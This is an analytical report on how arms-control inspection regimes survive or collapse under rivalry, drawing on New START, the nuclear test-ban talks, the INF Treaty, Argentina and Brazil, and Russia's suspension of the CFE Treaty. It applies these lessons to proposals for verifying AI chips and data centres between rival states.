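# How inspection regimes survive or fail under rivalry, and what this means for verifying AI computing

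## What inspection regimes do and how they end

States that agree to limit their weapons, or to use their reactors and chemical plants only for peaceful purposes, usually want some way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. This checking is called verification. An inspection regime consists of the declarations, notifications, visits and devices that the agreement provides for this purpose, and the body that runs them.

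Soviet governments objected to foreign inspectors for much of the Cold War, so the US–Soviet agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence work, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 brought inspectors onto missile bases. Under START I, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI that borrows from these precedents.

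Governments negotiate such arrangements when relations allow it, but relations change. Some regimes have kept working through years of hostility, while others have stopped within months of a quarrel. The question of which features predict that inspections will continue when the parties fall out has become practical again, because several researchers now propose that rival states, above all the United States and China, verify each other's AI computing.

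### The parts of a regime

New START, the treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had most of the parts of an inspection regime. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

A regime begins with a declaration in which each party lists its holdings of the limited items, where they are and what condition they are in. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, calls the opening figures a baseline. If a party declares 35,000 troops under a treaty that requires cuts of 10 percent a year, its later figures have to fall accordingly. Under New START, the parties shared a database with a unique identifier for each weapon. Inspectors can compare such a list with what they find instead of searching a whole country,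 and a missile missing from the list is itself evidence of a breach. If the declared items also carry physical tags, inspectors can check a random sample for tags instead of counting everything.

Declarations go out of date as soon as a missile moves, so the parties also notify each other of changes. American and Russian officials sent these notifications through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a dedicated channel between the two governments. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), from the US State Department, counted more than 2,300 notifications since the treaty took effect in 2011.

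In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit a declared or suspected site under agreed rules to check whether the paperwork is true. The *New START Treaty* provided for "Type One" inspections at missile, submarine and air bases, where inspectors confirmed the numbers and types of weapons and the warheads on them. "Type Two" inspections covered sites holding non-deployed weapons and formerly declared sites. Each side could make 18 visits a year, and in 2011 each made all 18. *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations, records that negotiators settled the details down to the flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape" that inspectors could carry.

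Rules on notice and access vary widely between regimes. Routine inspections follow a schedule, while short-notice and random ones keep some surprise. A challenge inspection follows an accusation or something close to one, so it is rare. In multilateral treaties, much then depends on the voting rule. A "red light" procedure lets the visit go ahead unless the treaty's governing body votes to stop it, while a "green light" procedure requires a vote in favor. Under what negotiators call managed access, hosts may shroud equipment unrelated to the treaty or switch off certain computers. UNIDIR describes "anytime anywhere" inspection as an ideal that states rarely achieve and should not always want.

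Inspection regimes use devices to cover the time between inspectors' visits. The best-developed system belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), distinguishes containment, meaning walls, containers and other structures that prevent undetected access to an item, from surveillance, meaning observation by inspectors or by recording devices such as cameras. A seal closes a container so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. These measures are meant to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where inspected items are. If there is a gap in the record, inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurements and have to count the stock again.

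The agency relies on such equipment because it has few inspectors for the number of sites it covers. The IAEA reports a core group of about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and in 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals. Some seals contain a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening, and inspectors can read certain models from a distance. Other seals are passive and have to be examined in person, so inspectors who are locked out learn nothing from them.

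People can also monitor a site continuously. Under START I, American monitors kept a permanent post at Russia's Votkinsk plant, which made mobile missiles. The Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring, and Russia rebuffed American efforts to restore it in New START, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that the United States could direct its satellites there.

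Even parties acting in good faith will disagree about what a rule means or what an inspector saw. Most regimes therefore include a commission to handle disputes, such as New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission. These commissions meet in private to encourage frankness. But a commission of two members has no majority and no casting vote, and UNIDIR observes that it can deadlock when relations are poor. Poor relations also produce the most serious disputes, so the commission is likely to handle those worst. If it deadlocks, the aggrieved party can only act on its own, up to leaving the treaty.

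National technical means support all other verification measures. They are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection systems, which need no access granted by the other side. The United States and Russia gathered most of their information this way and used data exchanges and inspections to confirm it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Treaties can make remote collection easier. Under Article X of New START, each party promised not to interfere with the other's technical means and not to hide weapons from them. START I went further by requiring the parties to open the roofs of missile silos on request, so that the other side could count what was inside by satellite.

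Satellites keep flying after a treaty ends, but they are a limited backstop. The promise not to interfere with them lapses with the treaty, and CFR warns that analysts who see an early-warning satellite go blind may now suspect an attack. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, expects intelligence estimates to widen from narrow figures to broad ranges once confidence erodes. Satellites are also bad at finding underground sites and small-scale activity inside large buildings.

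### Who does the inspecting

Under New START, the parties inspected each other. In such an arrangement, a government that wants to see more of its rival's bases has to show more of its own. Access can also collapse on both sides at once, because a state whose inspectors cannot get in has little reason to keep admitting the other side's.

The alternative is an international agency with permanent staff and a shared budget, such as the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The IAEA's director general appoints inspectors with the approval of its Board of Governors, and each state must accept them before they can work there. An agency is partly insulated from a quarrel between two members, because neither has to send its own officers to the other and a refusal by one state does not interrupt work in the rest. A board can also find a state in breach over that state's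 objection, which a two-member commission cannot do.

Agencies depend on their members for money, technical help and political backing, and they risk their impartiality if they rely on one member's intelligence. The United States supplied satellite photographs and lent a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft to the United Nations commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, and UNIDIR cites such help as a dilemma for both the giver and the receiver. This dependence is a reason to compare cases before assuming that an agency's inspections outlast those run by the parties themselves.

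### Accuracy and durability

Most writing on verification is about how well a regime detects cheating. The usual American standard is "effective verification", and UNIDIR gives much the same test: the regime should have a reasonable chance of revealing a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. Perfect detection is unnecessary because a fair risk of exposure may be enough to deter a would-be cheater.

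How soon the other parties need a warning depends on breakout time, which is the time a party needs to gain what the agreement was meant to prevent once it stops complying. A late warning may be enough if breakout takes years, but even a prompt one may be useless if it takes weeks.

Political durability is how long verification keeps working after relations between the parties worsen. It is separate from the ability to detect violations, and a regime that detects them well can still collapse early. New START gave each side what the State Department called a very detailed picture of the other's forces, yet its inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted, although the treaty had years to run. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 remains in force, but no organization exists to verify it, so there are no inspectors for a government to expel or to catch it cheating.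 The age of a treaty is therefore a poor measure of political durability.

The two properties also affect each other. A small discrepancy that friendly states would treat as a clerical matter can look like preparation for war to an enemy. As relations worsen, each side therefore wants more certainty about the other just as it becomes less willing to be inspected. A regime that was accurate enough when the parties signed it may fail to satisfy them ten years later, even if its rules and everyone's compliance have stayed the same.

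### The ways regimes end

Inspections can stop in several ways, and only some of them involve leaving the agreement.

- Expiry: the agreed term runs out, as New START's did on February 5, 2026.
- Withdrawal: a party leaves, usually after a notice period set in the text, as the United States and then Russia left the Open Skies Treaty on mutual surveillance flights.
- Suspension: a party stops carrying out obligations but remains a party, as Russia did with New START in 2023.
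- Obstruction: a party stays in but delays, narrows or withholds what inspectors need, which is what the IAEA's board found in Iran's handling of questions about undeclared sites.
- Loss of physical access: events keep inspectors away whatever the law provides, as when the IAEA pulled its staff out of Iran after the air strikes of June 2025.

Treaty texts deal with expiry, withdrawal and suspension very unevenly. Article XIV of the *New START Treaty* set a term of ten years, which could be extended by up to five. A party could withdraw on three months' notice if it stated which extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The article does not mention suspension, so it provides no procedure for a government that stops admitting inspectors without withdrawing.

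One kind of ending can also turn into another. In Iran, the IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and at the end of June it decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On July 2, 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency's November 2026 report, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), gives the director general's reply that no circumstances permit the suspension of safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He may well be right in law, but Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that month that inspectors had still not returned to the key sites. Once inspectors have lost access for a practical reason, a government that wants to keep them out need only decline to restore it, which is probably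 easier than expelling them.

### What there is to inspect in AI

Most proposals to verify agreements on AI start from hardware, because it is physical and inspectors can count it. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, comes mainly from AI chips, which are specialized processors that perform very many calculations at once. The biggest developers house these chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings with the electricity and cooling the chips need.

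Developers train a model by passing large amounts of data through chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, often for weeks or months. Running a model means using it after training to answer requests. The same chips can generally do both, so a correct chip count does not show what the owner is using them for. Compute verification therefore means checking claims about how many AI chips a party has, where they are and what they are used for. Location verification is the narrower task of using technical checks to confirm that a chip is in the country or facility where it is supposed to be.

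Many methods from older inspection regimes have counterparts in proposals for verifying AI computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have states gather their chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips are present and what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds cameras to guard against tampering and diversion, satellite and infrared images to find hidden sites, and checks on building plans, modeled on IAEA practice, to rule out secret rooms full of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would confine inspections to the largest clusters to protect trade secrets, and inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of interference with remote monitoring.

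Intelligence agencies probably know where the large data centers are, but a small computing cluster in an ordinary building is the kind of target that satellites miss.

Technical gaps also remain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal verification tools were not yet feasible, but argued that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centers, could often substitute for them. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about accuracy, but it does less for durability because it makes the regime depend more on visits, which a host government can stop by refusing entry.

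## Whether rivals need trust before they accept inspectors

When Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, he quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) points out that his remark did not settle how trust and verification affect each other. States may verify because they do not trust each other. In that case even enemies can use inspections, and a quarrel gives neither side a reason to stop them and might make them more valuable. Or a government may need some trust before it lets inspectors in, so that a quarrel removes one of the conditions that made inspections acceptable.

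### The two arguments

The argument that verification can replace trust has four steps:

1. A state can make its compliance visible by giving the other side enough access.
2. With enough access, the other side will detect cheating early and respond before the cheater gains much.
3. A state that expects this has no reason to cheat, however hostile its intentions.
4. Both sides save the cost of an arms race, so both prefer the agreement to none.

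American governments have often argued this way. John Kerry, then Secretary of State, said in 2015 that the Iran nuclear deal was based "exclusively on verification and proof".

According to Wheeler and colleagues, leading officials in the Reagan administration assumed in the early 1980s that apparent Soviet compliance concealed cheating, so no inspection report could have changed their minds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations it detects because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The institute also doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their aims. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that both sides have to be open to a deal before the technical questions of verification matter.

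The opposing argument starts from what else inspectors see:

1. Inspectors cannot learn only whether a state is complying. They also learn about its defenses, its factories and its weaknesses.
2. A rival could use this information in a war or an arms race.
3. The inspected state cannot take the information back or prevent its use.
4. Admitting inspectors therefore means accepting vulnerability, which a government will do only if it expects the rival not to exploit it.

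Soviet officials held a similar view. Roland Timerbaev, a senior diplomat, wrote in 1983 that arms agreements needed "a certain degree of mutual trust". Wheeler and colleagues agree, and they distinguish trust in a counterpart's intentions from trust in the counterpart's ability to keep promises. A leader may believe that a counterpart means no harm but doubt that the counterpart can deliver, because the counterpart faces opposition at home or an approaching election.

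### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model in which one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. The two bargain repeatedly over disputed issues. In each round, the first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in new weapons. The second state either offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as war or an arms buildup of its own.

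A lasting deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must detect cheating often enough to make it a bad bet. In slightly simplified notation:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one round, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not succeeded. The attempt costs k. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, S is the total that the two states gain from having a deal, and δ, which is less than 1, discounts the next round. The left side is the reward that a cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is exposed, either because the weapons appear or because monitors detect the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Better monitoring raises the left side, so a deal needs a minimum level of monitoring.

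The security requirement sets a maximum level of monitoring. Inspectors who can find hidden weapons can also find targets and recruit informants, and the more they learn, the more their government could gain by attacking or by building up its own forces. The inspected state can always shut the inspectors out and start arming. Both states must value the settlement more than these alternatives. If the minimum level of monitoring is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible that both would keep. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

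They also prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, some level of monitoring would always be enough to sustain a deal, even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the second state would learn of any cheating immediately and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. So verification can replace trust entirely, but only when inspectors learn nothing else of military value, which is rarely the case.

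How much inspectors learn depends on the weapon and the country. They could verify a ban on producing the fissile material for nuclear weapons by visiting a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into bombs might require inspections at many military bases. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military purposes, needs closer inspection because compliance and cheating look alike. This is a bigger problem where the building holds other secrets, as a data center with military customers would.

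A government can misread another's refusal to cooperate with inspectors, as the United States did with Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs, but it still obstructed inspectors, most often at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programs, but it also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting his life and his regime, while senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Using an international body did not solve the problem, because Iraq had good reason to think that the United States had access to that body's work. Iran similarly fears that inspection data will guide attacks.

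When the trade-off is severe, states can still limit weapons they can count from outside. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in yards where spies could watch. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces. Britain had refused the necessary inspections partly because they would have exposed its weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

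Trust has no real place in Coe and Vaynman's model, because they assume that each state knows what the other would gain from every outcome. Actual governments have to guess. A much simpler calculation, offered only as an illustration, brings the guess back in. Suppose a state stays in an inspection regime as long as

B > p × L

B is the state's benefit from staying in the regime, p is the chance that the rival exploits what it sees, and L is the loss if it does. Suppose B is 10 and L is 40. At p = 0.1, the expected loss (pL) is 4 and the state stays. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 12 and the state leaves, even though the treaty text has not changed and nobody has cheated. The break-even point is p = 0.25.

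Trust lowers p, while careful inspection design lowers L. If negotiators agreed to shroud the most sensitive equipment and cut L to 30, p × L at p = 0.3 would be 9, and the state would stay despite its suspicions. A crisis may raise B as well as p, because each side wants more certainty as relations worsen. Whether inspections survive then depends on whether B or p × L rises faster.

### Inspection as a signal

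A government has to infer p from what its rival does. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains how a state can influence that estimate with a costly signal, an action that a hostile state would be less willing to take. Kydd treats trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. His central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if such states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

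Opening a missile plant to inspectors could be such a signal. An honest state risks some manufacturing secrets, while a state cheating at the plant also risks exposure. But the signal is weak if a state cheats elsewhere and risks little by opening this plant. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments on Kydd's model that strongly supported the direction of the effects he predicted. But laboratory players don't have to persuade a general staff, so the experiments cannot show how much risk a real government would accept.

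In Kydd's account, a state willing to take a limited risk can offer some access first and then see whether its rival takes advantage. This avoids a circle in the trust argument, because enemies could never begin if access always required trust and only access could create trust.

### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear powers' first long dispute about inspectors was over a ban on nuclear tests. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The resulting moratorium began seven months later and lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the difficulties in the accompanying treaty talks to uncertainty about verification, pressure at home to resume testing, and each side's wish to win over public opinion.

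Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In an oral history from ADST (2016), an American diplomatic history association, a US participant recalled that Washington would not accept any plan without such visits. The Soviet government saw them as an opportunity for espionage. American officials judged that the Soviets' main worry was military, since access to their territory could reveal targets for a nuclear strike.

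The dispute over a nuclear test ban narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. In August 1960, according to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet side offered three against an American proposal of 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining of "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviet side said it might again accept two or three. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described a complete impasse in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. Washington had considered falling back to five or six, but Wiesner saw no evidence that Moscow would accept that. In April, the American and British ambassadors proposed 30 inspections over seven years, a little more than four a year, according to a press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

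*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than technical findings. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Opponents of a ban also used real science selectively. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and opponents stressed the assumptions under which this would be easiest.

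On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would permit no inspections and withdrew his earlier offer, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The negotiators replied that their governments would accept a test ban in three environments without inspection as a first step. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

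This outcome fits the trade-off well, since the parties banned the tests they could detect from outside. The trade-off is less good at explaining why they could not close the gap between three inspections a year and seven. Four more visits a year to a country the size of the Soviet Union would have added something to the risk of espionage, but hardly enough to make Moscow reject an arrangement it could accept at three. Wiesner thought that the Soviet Union might not want a ban at that time. Soviet offers of access also did not follow the state of relations. Moscow offered three inspections a few months after it had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and withdrew the offer in 1963, after Kennedy and Khrushchev had begun to cooperate. In this case political change came before the treaty but did not lead to access.

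### From Stockholm to the INF Treaty

In the first INF talks in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The missiles were small and mobile, and satellites could easily miss them. Soviet negotiators refused, and American officials gradually realized that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would let Soviet inspectors into plants that worked on stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended having no inspections.

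Five years later both governments accepted inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change mainly to a smaller L in the illustration above. American engineers designed a sensor for the exit of a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. The sensor measured enough of the second stage to tell the missiles apart without revealing the SS-25's technical details. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals mostly feared embarrassment and that inspections would barely change the balance of power.

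Wheeler and colleagues argue that the decisive change was in p. Mikhail Gorbachev met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985 and came away thinking he could work with Reagan. In 1986, Gorbachev told his negotiator at a Stockholm conference on military transparency in Europe to accept on-site inspections, over the objections of the General Staff, the defense ministry and the KGB. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, accused the negotiator of "state treason". After a second summit in Reykjavik, Gorbachev stopped making an INF agreement conditional on limits to American missile defense, and in June 1987 he accepted inspections at missile factories and storage sites. The United States offered no equivalent concessions, but it did not exploit Gorbachev's.

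The evidence that personal trust mattered is mixed. In his memoirs, Gorbachev called an April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a "milestone", but at the time he complained to Shultz of American "extortion" and told the Politburo that he was disappointed. The Stockholm decision also came after only one summit, and after Washington had rejected his plan for nuclear disarmament. It looks more like a signal, backed by a concession, from a leader who wanted to find out whether trust was possible than like the result of established trust.

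Wheeler and colleagues reject the common objection that the failing Soviet economy left Gorbachev no choice. They argue that economic weakness made his policy easier to sell at home, but that his main rivals for the leadership would probably have continued the confrontation. This is plausible, though it relies on a guess about leaders who never took office. It also attributes the outcome less to personal trust and more to the change of government in Moscow. Jane Vaynman's recent book makes a broader argument of this kind, summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*: uncertainty created by domestic political change, including new leaders and social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries.

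So political change came before access, but inspections still had to be designed carefully. At one point the Soviet side offered inspections inside missile factories, which was more than the Americans wanted, and in the final weeks the United States was still trying to keep Soviet inspectors out of some of its own sites. Even leaders who trusted each other had to satisfy distrustful officials. Once inspections began, Soviet officials complained that the scanner's images extended several centimeters beyond the agreed limit.

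### Measuring each other's explosions

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 let Soviet and American scientists measure each other's underground nuclear tests, the subject on which the talks of 1963 had failed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion at the Nevada Test Site. In September, American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at the test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The Americans preferred to use a cable in a hole close to the device. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it did so indicated the size of the explosion.

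The two governments then completed new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Access came after the political change of the mid-1980s but before ratification, and it gave both sides practical experience with the methods they were negotiating. The risk was also limited, because each side admitted visitors to only one explosion and prepared it for them. This was easier to accept than a yearly quota of visits to places the other side would choose.

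Technical cooperation can begin even earlier. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its members could work on detection before their governments agreed on a ban.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s, Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule, and both developed nuclear technology outside full international safeguards. Their relations improved before mutual inspections began. They settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while the generals were still in power. Civilian governments took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney then invited each other to sensitive nuclear sites, including the uranium enrichment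 plants that had caused the most suspicion.

Those visits mattered more as signals than as inspections. Each leader was showing a former rival a plant that his country had built in secret, but a president on a tour cannot account for nuclear material. Routine inspections came later. In 1991, the two governments created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Another agreement that year brought in the IAEA.

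ABACC is the clearest case of political change coming before inspections, so it is weak evidence about inspections between enemies. It still operates more than three decades after its creation, but Argentina and Brazil have not returned to their old rivalry, so neither government has had to decide whether to keep admitting inspectors from a country it fears. However, an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states can reach arms control agreements in tense periods as well as in better ones.

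## Suspension and withdrawal in the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty

The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) have had to inspect each other as renewed enemies, which Argentina and Brazil have not. The members of NATO and of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the treaty on November 19, 1990, as the Cold War was ending. Russia suspended it in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. For the sixteen years in between, Russia remained a party without carrying out the treaty, and the other parties had to decide how much of it to keep carrying out.

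A state that suspends a treaty can resume it without a new ratification, while one that withdraws must consent again to return. Under Article 72 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties must not obstruct a treaty's resumption while it is suspended. In *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*, the legal scholar Hollis (2007) found that states had hardly explored what this obligation requires. A suspending state that builds up its forces beyond the treaty's limits makes resumption harder, but requiring it to respect those limits would leave little of the treaty suspended.

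### What the treaty limited

The treaty allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. These limits were meant to make a surprise attack impossible. Equal ceilings meant deeper cuts for the Warsaw Pact, which had more weapons. The treaty also set limits by zone, including special limits for Europe's northern and southern flanks. Russia resented the flank limits because only it and Ukraine faced restrictions on where they could put weapons within their own territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*.

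The parties exchanged data on their forces every year and reported any change of 10 percent or more in a unit's equipment. Inspectors checked the data at "objects of verification", which were military units down to regiment level and sites for storing, repairing or destroying weapons. Each party had to accept a quota of inspections. It could refuse a visit to a declared site only if too many inspections would be under way on its territory at once.

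The parties had cut more than 58,000 weapons by May 1996, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and later totals exceed 72,000. The Arms Control Association counts some 6,000 inspections through 2008, although it also gives a looser figure of more than 4,000. By then the ceilings constrained few governments. In January 2007 the NATO parties held about 61,000 treaty-limited weapons against an allowance of nearly 102,000, and Russia held about 23,000 against 28,000. The treaty's main remaining value was therefore the information it produced, which Russia's suspension cut off.

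### The troops in Georgia and Moldova

The treaty balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991. As former Pact members joined NATO, the group limits made less sense. In Istanbul in November 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group limits with a ceiling for each country and a second ceiling for all weapons on its territory, including foreign ones. Foreign forces would need the host's consent, states would have to open 20 percent of their objects of verification to inspection, and new states could join the treaty.

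All 30 parties had to ratify the adapted treaty before it could take effect. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan did so, and Ukraine approved it but did not deposit its ratification documents. The NATO states did not ratify it because Russia had also promised at Istanbul to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and some were still there.

Russia had a reasonable complaint. The Istanbul promises were political commitments outside the treaty, and NATO governments had also made a political commitment to speed up ratification. Russia removed or destroyed its declared heavy weapons in Moldova by the agreed deadline at the end of 2001. The next year it said it had met the adapted treaty's weapons limits, and NATO accepted this. Meanwhile, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO without any treaty limits on their forces, because the original treaty had no provision for new members.

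NATO answered that the original treaty already banned stationing troops in a country without its consent. Moldova had repeatedly asked for the remaining Russian forces to leave, and ammunition stockpiles also remained there. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) conceded that none of its compliance concerns was militarily significant to the United States or to NATO as a whole, but added that troops stationed without consent always matter to the host country. NATO was defending a principle that its smaller partners needed, but as a result, the only version of the treaty that Russia still wanted never took effect.

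### Could one party suspend the treaty?

On July 14, 2007, Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty, and Russia notified the Netherlands, the treaty's depositary. The suspension took effect 150 days later, on December 12. Russia gave six reasons, including NATO's enlargement, American deployments in Bulgaria and Romania, and the delay in ratifying the adapted treaty. Many observers suspected that the real reason was an American plan for missile defenses in Poland and the Czech Republic.

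The Vienna Convention offers several grounds for suspension:

- Article 57 allows it if the treaty provides for it or if all the parties consent.
- Article 60 allows it in response to another party's material breach.
- Article 62 allows it after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do.

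Article XIX of the CFE Treaty lets a party withdraw on 150 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but the treaty has no clause on suspension. A state that relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to suspend a treaty normally has to give its reasons three months ahead. Russia did not at first say which legal ground it was using. In April 2007, when the first reports of a suspension appeared, Opinio Juris' *Russia “Suspends” Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* (2007) already raised the question of how this could be legal.

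Russia defended its suspension in a July 2008 note, which the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reproduces. It relied on the maxim that the greater includes the lesser. It argued that a state that may leave a treaty for good may also suspend it temporarily, on the same grounds and with the same notice.

Hollis had already weighed this argument. In its favor, suspension does less damage than withdrawal, so a legal system that values stable treaties should prefer it. But the Vienna Convention covers suspension and withdrawal in separate articles and never treats a right to one as a right to the other. The United States, Canada, Turkey and the Czech Republic objected that the CFE Treaty did not provide for suspension. Britain reserved the right to treat the suspension as a material breach.

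The objectors have the better reading of the text, but the question is not settled. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* argues, much as Russia did, that a withdrawal clause can cover suspension when a treaty has no separate clause for it. This argument also faces a practical objection that Russia did not have to answer. If withdrawal clauses always include suspension, a government can shut out inspectors under any treaty with such a clause and still remain a party to the treaty, avoiding the full political consequences of leaving.

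Domestic law may also have influenced the choice. Hollis points out that a 1995 Russian statute let the president suspend certain treaties in urgent cases but not terminate them on his own.

### Keeping the treaty going without Russia

Russia refused every inspection after December 12, 2007. By the end of November 2010, it had turned down 90 requests from the United States and its allies, 31 of them in that last year. It also stopped supplying data. It said it planned no buildup but did not consider itself bound by the treaty's limits.

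For almost four years the NATO states kept meeting their obligations toward Russia, even after Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008. They offered to move toward ratification as Russia acted on its Istanbul promises, and in 2010 they opened talks on a new framework. The talks stalled in mid-2011 because Russia would not accept the principle of host consent or resume implementing the original treaty.

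On November 22, 2011, the United States and its allies stopped sending Russia data and notifications and stopped accepting Russian inspections. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 16 states that made statements that day. Georgia followed a week later, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty*. Moldova followed in December.

This step was narrower than Russia's, because the American and British notes applied only to Russia and only while Russia failed to meet its obligations. Both governments promised to keep to the weapons ceilings and to carry out the whole treaty toward all other parties. The United States later called such measures lawful countermeasures, meaning proportionate responses to another state's breach. Britain said it hoped to encourage Russia to return, but Russia did not return.

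Russia stayed in the treaty's Joint Consultative Group, which met in Vienna to handle disputes, until March 2015. It blamed NATO's failure to ratify the adapted treaty, according to The Moscow Times (2023), and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russia Officially Backs Out of CFE Agreement* reported that Russian diplomats also cited NATO's expansion. Russia's departure probably made little practical difference, because Russia had been able to veto any decision about its own conduct. Belarus stayed in the group and came to represent Russian interests there, according to Rosa Hernández's *Allies Ponder the Future of the CFE Treaty* (2023).

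The other parties kept inspecting one another. According to the State Department, the United States and its allies carried out 10 inspections in Belarus, 5 in Armenia, 4 in Azerbaijan and 26 in Ukraine in the first eleven months of 2010. Five of the inspections in Ukraine took place under bilateral agreements that used the treaty's procedures. Belarus accepted inspections above its quota if the visitors paid for them.

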